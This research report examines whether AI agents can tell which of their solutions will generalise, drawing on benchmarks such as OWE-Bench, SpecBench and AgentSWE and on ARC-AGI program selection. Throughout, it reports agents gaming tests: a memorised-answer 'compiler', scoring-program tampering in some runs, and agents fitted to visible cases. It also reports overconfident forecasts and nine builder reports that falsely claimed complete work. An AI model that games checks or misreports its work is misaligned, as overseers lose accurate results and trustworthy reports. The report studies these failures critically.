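# Can language models judge which solutions will generalise?

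## What it means to judge whether a solution will generalise

A solution generalises when it performs well on cases other than those used to find or choose it. Statisticians and engineers have long worried about this, because a rule, model or machine that works on the cases at hand may fail on new ones. Language models now produce solutions in large numbers. Many work as agents, taking many steps and using tools, for example to run code. An agent often ends up with several answers to one task, and someone, possibly the agent itself, has to decide which will generalise.

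Suppose an agent must write a small SQL database from a written specification. It can run tests that each check one feature, such as selecting rows or joining two tables. After some hours it has five versions that pass every test, and it may submit only one. The submission will be scored on hidden tests that combine these features, for example in a single query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters the groups. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks with this split between visible and hidden tests, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Every model tested could get near-full marks on the visible tests, but marks on the hidden tests varied widely.

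This difficulty predates agents. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that wrote a very large number of programs for each contest problem. About 99% of them failed the example tests and were discarded, but thousands could still remain, and only ten submissions were allowed.

In this report, a candidate solution is a program, model, design, method or rule proposed as an answer to a task. The provided cases are the examples, tests or data that the system can access while it works on the solution, and the hidden cases are those used to score it that the system cannot access. A judge is a model that compares or scores candidate solutions. An agent can judge its own work.

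### Producing, ranking, forecasting

Most benchmarks measure only whether an agent can produce a solution that generalises, by reporting how well its final work scored. Judging whether a solution will generalise is a separate task, because an agent could write an excellent database without knowing that it was excellent. Ranking means ordering several candidates by their hidden scores, or at least finding the best. Forecasting means predicting the hidden score of a single candidate.

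Ranking solutions is in one respect easier than forecasting their scores. A drop that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their order, but a forecaster has to predict its size. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, built by closely following the original recipe. Existing models' accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new test set, but their order stayed almost exactly the same. Using the old scores as predictions would have ranked the models well but overestimated their accuracy.

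Medical statisticians call the two abilities discrimination and calibration. *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* defines discrimination as the ability to put patients in the correct order of outcome. Calibration is how closely stated forecasts or confidence match what happens. For example, among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should have the event. The article *Calibration* points out that a model can discriminate well even when its risk estimates are too high for every patient.

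Language models show a similar split when they predict their own success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated how many of 1,140 Python tasks it would solve, though most could tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Both papers studied forecasts about whole tasks, which is different from choosing among finished candidates. In *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to candidates. They examined separately whether agents know which version is better and whether they know that a version will hold up.

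### Five candidates and two judges

An invented example shows how much a judge's ranking accuracy can differ from its forecasting accuracy. Five candidates all score 100 on the provided cases. Judge H (for "high") ranks them correctly by hidden score but forecasts every hidden score 30 points too high. Judge S (for "shuffled") forecasts the five true hidden scores but assigns most of them to the wrong candidates.

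| Candidate | Provided score | Hidden score | Forecast of Judge H | Forecast of Judge S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 100 | 35 | 65 | 35 |
| D | 100 | 30 | 60 | 25 |
| E | 100 | 25 | 55 | 40 |
| Average | 100 | 40 | 70 | 40 |

Judge S is right on average but useless for choosing, because it would submit B. Judge H would submit A, the best of the five. But if a candidate needs 60 points to be fit for use, Judge H would approve A, B, C and D, and three of those would fail.

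**The gap** is a property of the candidate, whoever judges it:

gap = score on provided cases − score on hidden cases

A has a gap of 30 points and E has one of 75; the average is 60. Cole and colleagues warn against reading a large gap as proof of overfitting, which means fitting features of the provided cases that do not hold in the hidden ones, because the hidden cases may simply be harder. The ImageNet researchers explained their drop this way. Zhao and colleagues call the same difference the "reward hacking gap" and treat a positive value as a sign that the agent gamed its tests, but an agent that honestly tried to make its features work together and failed would produce the same number.

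**Pairwise accuracy** is how often a judge picks the better of two candidates:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in the right order ÷ all pairs

Five candidates make ten pairs. Judge H orders all ten correctly, for a score of 100%. Judge S orders five correctly (A over D, B over C, B over D, B over E, C over D), for a score of 50%, about what random guessing would score.

**Rank correlation** measures the agreement between two whole orderings, from −1 (reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Spearman's version, with n candidates and d the difference between a candidate's true rank and its forecast rank, the formula is

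rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For Judge H, every d is zero and the result is 1. Judge S ranks the candidates B, E, C, A, D, so the differences for A to E are 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 20, so the result is 1 − 120/120 = 0.

**Coverage** tests forecasts that come with a range:

coverage = intervals that contain the hidden score ÷ all intervals

A judge's 80% intervals should contain the hidden score four times in five. Suppose Judge H's intervals extend 20 points either side of each forecast. Its interval for A starts at 80 but the true score is 70, and its other four intervals miss in the same way, so its coverage is 0%. Judge S's intervals extend 35 points either side and miss only A, which gives the intended coverage of 80%, but only because they are wider. An interval from 0 to 100 would always contain the score but would be uninformative. Real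 systems tend to give intervals that are too narrow. The agents in *OWE-Bench* gave 80% intervals that contained the hidden score in 55% of runs, and in *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of numerical forecasting, the best model's 90% intervals contained the true value 79.1% of the time.

**The share of the oracle's gain** measures what a judge's choice is worth. The oracle is an imaginary chooser that sees the hidden scores and always picks the best candidate:

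share = (chosen − random) ÷ (oracle − random)

Here "chosen" is the hidden score of the judge's pick, and "random" is the average hidden score of the candidates. Judge H picks A and gets (70 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 100%. Judge S picks B and gets (40 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40), or 0%.

Researchers who choose among algorithms have long used a similar measure. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) uses the single algorithm that does best overall as its baseline, which is harder to beat than random choice, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The oracle's score is also slightly inflated, because it picks after seeing the hidden scores, including their noise. When Cole and colleagues rescored building-design programs on 16 new buildings, the programs with the best provided scores beat the ones the oracle had picked using scores on the original hidden buildings.

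A judge's scores can correlate well with the true scores and still be poor for choosing between solutions. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) reports a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over 5,000 prompts, yet using them to pick the best of four answers achieved only 21% of the oracle's gain. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts in how good their answers were overall, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27. The judge also gave two answers the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. If four answers have true scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge ties them all, a random pick has an expected score of about 0.74. For choosing a solution, pairwise accuracy and rank correlation are therefore informative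 only when measured among candidates for the same task.

Judge H is also easier to correct than Judge S. Subtracting 30 from every forecast would make Judge H perfect, but subtracting a fixed number would not help Judge S. Correcting Judge H does require knowing that the gap is 30 points. Across the *OWE-Bench* tasks, the average gap ranged from slightly below zero to about 70 points, so a correction that suited one task would be badly wrong on another.

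### Why the provided cases cannot settle the matter

One agent in *SpecBench* submitted a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. It can match a genuine compiler on those inputs, so nobody could tell the two apart from a test report that covers only them. The same problem can arise without any trickery.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and none was tasty. Each of the two untried kinds may be tasty or not, so four possible answers fit the six tastings. Any rule that predicts the untried kinds is completely right under one of these answers, half right under two and completely wrong under one. If the four answers are equally likely, every rule has an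 expected error of one half, the same as a coin toss. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this result to learning methods in general.

Any procedure that goes from data alone to a conclusion needs an inductive bias, a built-in leaning towards some answers over others. A preference for simple rules is one example. The database agent also needs an assumption about what the hidden queries will be like, and the specification supplied it by stating that people would use the features in combination. Some researchers have made the broader claim that all learning methods are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rightly reject this, because treating every possible completion as equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

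How much a judge has to assume depends on where the hidden cases come from. If the hidden and provided cases are random samples from the same source, the standard method is to keep some data out of the fitting and compare the candidates on it. The resulting validation score is a fair estimate of the hidden score, apart from luck. If the hidden cases differ in kind (a distribution shift), a validation score from the old source doesn't guarantee anything about the new one.

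Two tasks in *OWE-Bench* show the contrast. In one, agents had to train a model on chess puzzles, and the hidden puzzles were drawn in the same way as the provided ones. The average gap was 0.1 points. In the other, agents had to find a way to detect faulty bearings from vibrations, on machines that were not in the provided data. Every candidate scored perfectly on the provided data, so those scores could not be used to rank them, and the average gap was 67 points.

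A model can also score well on held-out data by relying on a cue that may be missing elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Held-out photographs from the same collection would have the ink too, so relying on it would raise the classifier's score. In their own experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed (the number that starts the random part of training). The models scored equally well on held-out data from the original source but behaved differently when tested under other conditions. Held-out scores alone therefore give a developer no basis for choosing among these models.

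*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can determine a classifier's accuracy on new cases without an assumption about how the data has shifted, even with complete knowledge of the old source and of the new inputs without their correct answers. Suppose more of a clinic's patients arrive with a cough than before. The mix of patients may have changed, while those with a cough are as likely as before to have each illness. Or one illness may have become more common, while still producing its usual symptoms. Both explanations can fit the same records, but they imply different accuracies for the same diagnostic program.

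### What a judge can draw on

Test results are the most direct evidence for these assumptions. They include validation scores and the results of tests that the agent writes for itself, though the agent's own tests often check the same things as the provided cases. Reading the solution can also reveal problems that a score doesn't show, such as a table of memorised answers, without running the code. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave language models only the text of pairs of machine-learning programs and a written report on the data. The better of their two main models picked the stronger program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs.

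Knowledge of the field helps a judge guess which differences will matter, for instance that a bearing may vibrate differently in another machine. A judge can also use records of how similar solutions scored on hidden cases. It can read these records, or a developer can train it on them by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely). Because the records contain hidden scores, they are the most direct way for a judge like H to learn how much to subtract.

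## Whether agents can tell that their own work will hold up on unseen cases

The fullest evidence on how agents judge their own solutions comes from *OWE-Bench*, an engineering benchmark that Cole and colleagues at Mercor published in November 2026. Each of its 26 tasks gives an agent a starting solution, some visible cases and 4 to 18 hours to work. The agent decides what to test, which version to submit and when to stop. A separate program then scores the submission on hidden cases. Fourteen models attempted every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 runs.

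A score of 0 means the agent's solution is no better than the starting one, and 100 is an estimate of the best result that current technology allows. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 54.6 and the weakest averaged 1.1. No task has a pass mark, so an agent has to decide whether its work is good enough.

### What the agents had to build

In one task, the agent improves a program that designs concrete frames for buildings. The program must produce cheap designs for ten hidden buildings of 6 to 20 storeys, and a design earns points only if it passes the structural checks. The buildings provided to the agent come from the same source as the hidden ones.

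In another task, the agent designs an electric aircraft. It has a parts catalogue, the autopilot's code and twelve test flights, but it cannot run the simulator that will score the design. That simulator flies the aircraft under 34 hidden conditions, with three missions and varied wind, chosen to differ from the test flights.

A third task asks for a program that turns drawings of machined parts, with no dimensions marked, into editable 3D models. The example drawings come with the correct parts, so an agent can keep adjusting its program until it reproduces them. The best program from Google's Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two of the example parts exactly. Given a hidden drawing of a similar bracket, it produced a short, straight block instead of a leaning upright, and scored zero.

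Cole and colleagues also used the same formula to score the final submissions on the provided cases for 21 of the 26 tasks. Four of the other tasks require forecasts about the hidden cases, so there is nothing to score on the provided ones. Scoring the fifth would have taken too much computing time. The ranking and forecasting results come from the 21 tasks.

### Picking the best of eight runs

Suppose someone has the eight submissions that one model produced for one task and must pick one. A random pick had an average hidden score of 25.8. Picking the submission with the best provided score raised the average to 32.2, and the oracle's pick scored 38.0. The share of the oracle's gain was therefore

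(32.2 − 25.8) ÷ (38.0 − 25.8) = 52%

Picking by provided score helped on 20 of the 21 tasks. The gain was 6.4 points, and leaving out any one task or model changed it by less than a point. The share was about the same with two submissions to choose from as with eight. When the researchers flew the aircraft under new conditions, picking by provided score kept most of its advantage over a random pick.

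Picking by provided score often went wrong in individual cases, though. It did worse than a random pick in 44 of the 294 combinations of model and task. In a separate experiment with pairs of runs on five tasks, the submission with the higher provided score was better in 69% of pairs. Picking by provided score achieved 71% of the oracle's gain in both physical engineering and machine learning, but only 34% in software, where the provided tests missed many errors.

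A short script could make this choice by comparing eight numbers, so the 52% measures how good the evidence was, not how well an agent would use it. On some tasks the agent didn't have that evidence. Agents designing aircraft, for example, could not compute their own provided score.

The agents' forecasts are a more direct measure of their own judgement. After each run, the researchers asked the same model to predict the hidden score. Picking the run with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the oracle's gain, compared with 50% for picking by the provided score on the same runs. The models ranked the runs slightly worse than the provided score alone did, even though they could read a full log of the work, including the agent's own test results. However, each forecast concerned a single run, so this doesn't show how well the models would compare two submissions side by side.

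Agents also choose between versions within a run, because only the last version they submit counts. On average, that version scored less than 2 points below the best one they had submitted. The gap was largest on aircraft design, where some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one. Choosing among the submitted versions by provided score would have added less than a point on average. But work tends to improve during a run, so an agent that always submitted its latest version without comparing versions would probably have lost little too. This weakens the results as evidence that agents judge their own versions well, which is how Cole and colleagues interpret them.

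Agents seem to be poorer judges of when to stop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when it was told it had eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs ended within four hours. With the four-hour limit, it often stopped after about an hour, when it could still have improved the design considerably. Its decision to stop evidently depended on the stated deadline as well as the state of the work.

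Being able to pick the better of two runs doesn't make up for giving each run less time. In a randomised test on five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol worked either once with the full time limit or twice with half of it. When they worked twice, they submitted the run with the better provided score. The single long run scored 5.7 points higher, and would have scored 3.4 points higher even if an oracle had chosen between the two short ones.

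### Forecasting the hidden score

Cole and colleagues gave each model the task instructions and the log of one of its own finished runs. In a single call without tools, the model predicted the run's scores on the provided and hidden cases, with an 80% interval for the hidden score. In the prompt, they pointed out the difference between provided and hidden cases and asked for the main risk, which should have made the forecasts more cautious.

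All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average (95% confidence interval 18 to 25). The average error ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0, one of the weakest models, to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models' 80% intervals contained the hidden score in only 55% of runs. Nearly all the misses were overestimates, with the score falling below the interval in 44% of runs.

The average overestimate of 21 points is not, on its own, much evidence about judgement. The average hidden score was about 26, so the average forecast must have been about 47. A forecaster that knew nothing and always guessed the middle of the scale would have made a similar error.

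The gap that the agents expected is more informative, because it is the difference between two forecasts about the same run. They expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, but the real difference was 17.6 points. Underestimating this gap accounts for roughly 12 of the 21 points, and overestimating the provided scores accounts for the rest. Agents also underestimated the gap on the 14 tasks where their forecasts of the provided score were within 5 points of the truth. On those tasks they expected a gap of 7 points, and the real one was 20. The researchers picked out these tasks after seeing the results, so this comparison is less reliable than one planned in advance.

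The size of the gap, and how much of it the agents expected, depended on how the provided cases related to the hidden ones:

| Provided cases | Tasks | Gain from picking by provided score | Gap | Share of the gap that agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the hidden cases | 9 | 6.3 points | 10.6 points | about 20% |
| Supplied with their correct answers | 4 | 6.6 points | 20.9 points | 55% |
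| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 6.3 points | 23.8 points | 27% |

Before reading any forecasts, Cole and colleagues set a test for their main claim, that agents cannot judge how well their work will do on unseen cases. The claim would pass if the forecasts were higher than the hidden scores and if agents foresaw less than half of the gap in the tasks where it was largest. The second condition held for the tasks with deliberately different cases but narrowly failed for those with supplied answers, where agents foresaw 55% of the gap. Perhaps the agents understood that a program adjusted to known answers would look better than it was, though they still underestimated the effect by almost half.

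The gaps behind the "same source" average varied widely. Seven of the nine tasks had gaps below 7 points, while the other two, both software tasks, had gaps of 25 and 54 points. The benchmark counts software's speed or size only if it gives correct results on the hidden cases, so one rare error can turn a high score into zero. One software submission in seven passed every provided check and then scored zero.

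Ranking was also harder on tasks with large gaps. Across the 21 tasks, the rank correlation between gap size and the share of the oracle's gain was −0.81. The ImageNet classifiers stayed in nearly the same order because they all lost similar amounts of accuracy. In most of the *OWE-Bench* tasks with large gaps, either some candidates lost much more than others or the provided scores could not separate them at all.

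Picking by provided score tended to achieve less of the oracle's gain when the gap between provided and hidden scores was larger. At one extreme, a task on fast code for graphics processors had an average gap of zero, and picking by provided score achieved all of the gain. At the other, a task on filling in cloud-covered parts of satellite images, where the hidden images showed new regions, had a gap of 70 points, and picking by provided score achieved 9% of the gain. Aircraft design is a partial exception, with a gap of 13 points and 83% of the gain achieved. An agent that expects a large gap therefore has reason to doubt its ranking of the candidates as well as their scores.

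Agents did not expect gaps this large even when the task made them likely. They expected to lose 15 to 18 points on the satellite task and on the bearing-fault task, which tests on machines absent from the provided data. They forecast hidden scores between 75 and 82, but the actual averages were between 24 and 33.

The forecasts were made from a log after the run, so they may differ from what an agent would have said while working. This is somewhat less of a concern because Kaddour and colleagues found that their coding agents were overconfident both before starting and after finishing. In one example, the estimated chance of success rose from 72% before any code was written to 78% partway through.

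### How much of the gap is overfitting

Some of the 17.6-point gap was unavoidable, because the data provided in the bearing-fault and satellite tasks come, by design, from other machines or regions. Without these two tasks, the average gap is 12.3 points.

Researchers can estimate how much of a gap comes from harder hidden cases by measuring the gap on the same split for a reference solution that nobody fitted to the provided cases. Cole and colleagues did this for the concrete buildings, using the best-known designs as the reference. The agents' gap was about 11 points larger (95% confidence interval 2 to 19). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counts for more among the hidden buildings. Overfitting could explain some of the rest, but the estimate is imprecise and covers one of 21 tasks.

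Deliberate cheating explains very little. The researchers looked for attempts to gain points without doing the engineering work and found them in 38 of the 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. Tampering with the scoring program never raised a score. Eight other attempts earned points, which the researchers set to zero.

Gemini 4 Argon shows the clearest sign of overfitting. Its average gap between provided and hidden scores was 35 points, compared with 10 to 22 for the other thirteen models. Every model faced the same hidden cases, so their difficulty cannot explain the difference. In two of the 3D-modelling tasks, Argon ranked first on the provided parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden parts. Across the three tasks of this type, its run with the best provided score did no better on the hidden parts than a random run. Over the whole benchmark, ranking the models by provided scores instead of hidden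 scores would have moved Argon from eighth place to fifth. The order of the fourteen models otherwise changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.96 between provided and hidden scores.

The selection of tasks probably makes the average gap look larger than it would be in ordinary engineering. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 entered the benchmark. The researchers rejected a task if a leading agent's average score over three attempts got two thirds of the way from the starting solution's score to the estimated best. This filter would have removed tasks where agents did well on both the provided and the hidden cases, but could have kept tasks where they did well only on the provided ones. It also keeps hidden scores low, which makes optimistic forecasts look worse. It has less effect on comparisons among submissions for the same task.

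### Why more checking did not help

Agents overestimated their work even though they tested it a great deal, so more testing alone may not help. In 89% of runs, the log contained the agent's estimate of its score, and these estimates were 25 points too high on average. Agents that had measured their provided score still overestimated the hidden score by 18.5 points. This is close to the 20.4-point gap between the two scores on those tasks, so the agents were more or less using the provided score as their forecast.

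Cole and colleagues then tested whether an instruction to validate would help. They started with 192 finished submissions by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Half were for the concrete buildings, and half were for a task on arranging a program's functions so that it loads fewer memory pages at start-up. They gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each submission.

This happened twice for every submission, with different instructions each time. One version only asked for an improvement. The other told the agent to measure the current submission on the provided cases, set some of them aside if possible, and keep the original unless a change proved better.

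The instruction made agents more likely to submit the original unchanged, which they did in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction. But the average hidden scores differed by only 0.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval (−1.8 to 1.7) excludes a large effect in either direction. The extra caution mainly prevented good changes. The share of runs that improved the submission fell from 54% to 35%, while the share that made it worse fell only from 25% to 23%.

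In 80 of the 92 runs that made the submission worse on the hidden cases, the provided score stayed the same or rose, so an agent that followed the instruction perfectly would have accepted most of these changes.

On the 3D-modelling tasks, many of the agents' programs check their 3D model against the input drawing or scan and correct any differences. Programs with such a check had about the same gap between provided and hidden scores as programs without one. Disabling the check in 16 of GPT-6.1 Sol's programs lowered the provided scores by 47 points and the hidden scores by 26. The checks helped on unseen parts, but they helped more on the parts the agent had used to develop them, which widened the gap.

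In one task, agents had to speed up MicroPython, a small Python interpreter for simple devices, and the hidden cases were programs they hadn't seen. GPT-6.1 Sol added shortcuts that made individual practice programs faster but did little to improve the interpreter's core. It measured speed only on those practice programs, where the improvement was real, so repeating the measurement would not have revealed that the improvement didn't carry over to other programs.

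On the bearing-fault task, GPT-6.1 Sol built a simulator to produce test cases beyond the provided data and tuned its solution on them. But the simulated cases were much easier than those from the real new machines, and the agent assumed that some fault patterns would look the same from one machine to another. Good results on the simulator could not have shown that these assumptions were wrong.

An agent's code can pass the tests available to it and still fail on unseen cases. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own code over many steps, describes a web-page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of one type of element wrong. The public tests checked that type of element twice and the hidden tests checked it 22 times. Tests that the agent writes itself have a further weakness, because if the agent has misread the specification, its tests will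 contain the same misreading. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a coding benchmark, solutions that passed the agent's own final tests passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, while comparable solutions that failed their own tests did so 47.9% of the time.

Cole and colleagues conclude that which cases the checks cover matters more than how often agents check. Their failure analyses mostly support this. They examined one model's runs on each of the seven tasks where the provided scores were the worst guide to performance on hidden cases. In five of the seven, the main failure was that the model didn't test its work on cases like the hidden ones.

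The satellite task doesn't fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 did test its solution on a new region, saw that its neural network did worse there, and kept the network anyway. *Multi-step SWE* reports many similar failures, in which the agent's session contained evidence of a defect but the agent explained it away or stopped regardless. In half of the *OWE-Bench* runs, the agent also named a risk that its work might not generalise, yet forecasts for those runs were as overoptimistic as for the rest. Better tests would therefore solve only part of the problem, because agents also fail to act on warnings they have already found.

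### When the solution is itself an agent

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found even larger gaps when they asked coding agents to build other agents. Ten of the 25 tasks involve building a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten more involve adding features to an existing agent, and five involve getting a higher score on a known benchmark. In the first two kinds of task, the coding agent sees a written requirement and two example cases. Six held-out cases then test the finished agent, and a language model grades the results against criteria drawn from the requirement.

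The five models in the main comparison, which are older than the strongest ones in *OWE-Bench*, averaged 11.2 out of 100 on held-out cases when they built new agents from scratch. Eleven of the 50 runs finished with at least 90 on the visible cases, but those 11 averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. A near-perfect visible score therefore didn't guarantee a working product. The runs come from different tasks and models, so this comparison doesn't measure how well visible scores rank several solutions to one task.

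One of the eleven runs produced an agent for analysing databases. Qwen3.6, a small model, wrote a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two visible requests and ran queries written for them. It scored 96 on the visible cases. Five of the six held-out requests ended almost at once with an error because the script did not recognise the request type, and the sixth failed because the script looked for a table that did not exist. The feedback on the last visible test had already included a note that part of the output was hard-coded.

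Some of the gap comes from the benchmark's design, because the held-out cases deliberately test parts of the requirement that the two examples leave out. A builder can know about these parts from the requirement, but its visible score doesn't measure whether it handles them.

The five tasks based on existing benchmarks give a cleaner comparison, because their visible and held-out cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, the chosen versions improved on the starting agent by 13.1 points on the visible cases and by 1.8 on the held-out ones. Luck contributed to this difference, because the procedure kept whichever version scored highest on 10 to 50 visible cases. In 19 of the 25 runs, the winner beat the runner-up by at most one solved case, a margin that is often due to chance.

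But Wang and colleagues also found that in 14 of the 25 runs, the model had fitted its agent to the visible types of task. On a benchmark of office work, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and gave its agent a ready-made plan for each visible category. The agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell by 15.1 on the held-out ones.

Wang and colleagues tried to help the builders by showing them more cases. Going from no visible cases to two raised held-out scores by about 30 points on the two tasks they tested. Going from two to four brought no further gain, and on one task the score fell from 33.5 to 15.2. They also told builders to invent at least six test cases that differed in structure from the examples. This instruction addresses the lack of coverage directly and goes further than the validation instruction in *OWE-Bench*, which relied on the provided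 cases.

The average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 for PDF translation and from 29.6 to 31.2 for making slides, but with three runs per condition, differences of this size could be chance. It is still unclear whether agents can close the gap by inventing better tests.

*AgentSWE* provides strong evidence that solutions can look finished and fail on new cases, but much weaker evidence about whether the builders knew this. Wang and colleagues did not ask the builders to predict their held-out scores, and on the five benchmark-based tasks the final version was chosen by a fixed rule. The closest evidence is an audit of 61 final reports, nine of which contained claims contradicted by the builder's own records. In all nine, the builder claimed that the work was complete. The audit found no such contradictions in the 21 reports where the builder admitted incomplete work or failure.

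The audit compared each report with what the builder had done and seen, and did not count a later failure on held-out cases as a contradiction. If a builder reported its visible score accurately, the audit would therefore treat the report the same whether the builder expected a held-out score of 90 or 10.

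## Choosing among rules that fit the same few examples

Two examples are enough to create the problem. Suppose an unknown rule turns 1 into 1 and 2 into 4. The rule may be x², which turns 3 into 9, or 3x − 2, which turns 3 into 7. Both are right on every provided case, and they have endless company, because the formula

x² + c(x − 1)(x − 2)

fits the two examples whatever the value of c. The added term is zero at 1 and at 2. Setting c to 0 gives x², and setting it to −1 gives 3x − 2. At 3 the formula gives 9 + 2c, so the right choice of c can produce any answer at all.

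### Preferring the shorter rule

One way to choose is to prefer the rule with the shortest description when every rule is written in the same language. A rule that is L bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight.

Suppose rules are written in a language of 16 symbols, including the digits, x and the arithmetic signs, and each symbol takes 4 bits. The rule x × x has three symbols and takes 12 bits, while 3 × x − 2 has five and takes 20. Because x × x is 8 bits shorter, it gets 2⁸ = 256 times the weight. If these were the only two candidates, x × x would have a probability of 256/257, or 99.6%.

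That confidence depends on the language. Another language might describe a straight line by just its slope and intercept, which takes three symbols (3, −, 2). If it also had no multiplication sign, x² might need a loop of six symbols. Then 3x − 2 would take 12 bits and x² would take 24, so the straight line would get 4,096 times the weight. A rule's length in two general-purpose languages can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates one into the other. This fixed amount hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but with two examples it can be far larger than the lengths of the rules themselves.

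A preference for short descriptions should also penalise memorisation, but only with enough examples. In the first language, a bare list of the examples (1, 1, 2, 4) takes 16 bits, fewer than 3x − 2 takes, although the list has no answer for 3. Each new example adds 8 bits to the list and nothing to a rule that already predicts it, so a correct rule soon becomes shorter than the list. A mathematical bound also links short descriptions to small gaps, but it is far too loose to help with two or three examples.

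The shorter rule is wrong when the examples come from a source that follows a longer one. If the numbers are tile counts for squares x tiles wide, the answer for 3 is 9. If they are prices for x tickets at 3 each, with 2 off the order, the answer is 7. Someone who knew where the numbers came from could choose correctly without comparing the rules' lengths.

### Puzzles with three demonstrations

ARC-AGI is a family of benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019 to test this kind of inference. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average in the original set. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a test input and must produce its output, with every cell correct. Current rules allow two guesses. Unlike the agents in *OWE-Bench*, the solver can see the input it will be tested on.

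In *MADIL*, Ferré (2025) works through a puzzle in which coloured lines divide the input into quarters, with a shape in the top-left one. The output shows that shape in a new colour, mirrored to the right and downwards. One program that solves the puzzle uses the majority colour of the input grid as the new colour, while Ferré's program uses the colour of the dividing lines. The two programs would produce different outputs for a grid whose lines were not in the majority colour.

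Ferré's system chooses by description length. It breaks the grids into patterns such as a background, a symmetry or a set of sub-grids, and looks for the model with the smallest total:

total length = bits for the rule + bits for the examples, given the rule

The first term penalises rules that build in too much detail, and the second penalises rules that explain little. In the puzzle above, the winning program does not specify a background colour, so it would also work on a new background, although no demonstration requires that.

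The system solved 7% of puzzles in the 2024 ARC Prize, an annual contest, while the best entries built on language models solved 55%. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger also pick the programs that best compress the examples. Their system solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Neither score measures how well length ranks rules, because a puzzle also goes unsolved when the search never finds the right program.

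### Discarding the programs that fail

Language models can write candidate programs directly, which makes the search much easier. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, built a system that does this with DeepSeek V3.2, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Five agents describe the patterns they find in the demonstrations. Five more read these descriptions, and each writes a Python program. The system runs every program on the demonstration inputs and counts how many outputs each one gets exactly right. A program that passes at least half of the demonstrations, but not all, gets one round of correction.

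The system then ranks the programs by the number of demonstrations they pass. If several programs produce the same output for the test input, it keeps only the highest-ranked one. It breaks ties by the order in which the programs arrived, and submits the top two outputs.

On the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a randomly chosen program was right 46.4% of the time. Choosing by fit to the demonstrations raised this to 54.75% with one guess and 57.5% with two. Moghe and Chin conclude that choice is close to optimal, since it reaches about 95% of the score available from these candidates. But that figure counts up from zero and allows two guesses. It implies that an oracle would score about 60.5%, so with one guess the share of the oracle's gain is

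(54.75 − 46.4) ÷ (60.5 − 46.4) = 59%

This is close to the 52% that picking by the provided score achieved in *OWE-Bench*. Moghe and Chin are still right that better candidates would help more than choosing better among them, because even the oracle would leave about 40% of the puzzles unsolved. On most puzzles, either nearly all the programs were right or none were.

Fitting every demonstration is good but not conclusive evidence that a program is correct. In a second system, which can look for new patterns when a program fails, 65.8% of 1,983 runs ended with a program that fit every demonstration, but only 56.2% of the candidate programs passed the test. So at least about one in seven of the fitting programs failed it, and the proportion is higher if some programs passed without fitting every demonstration.

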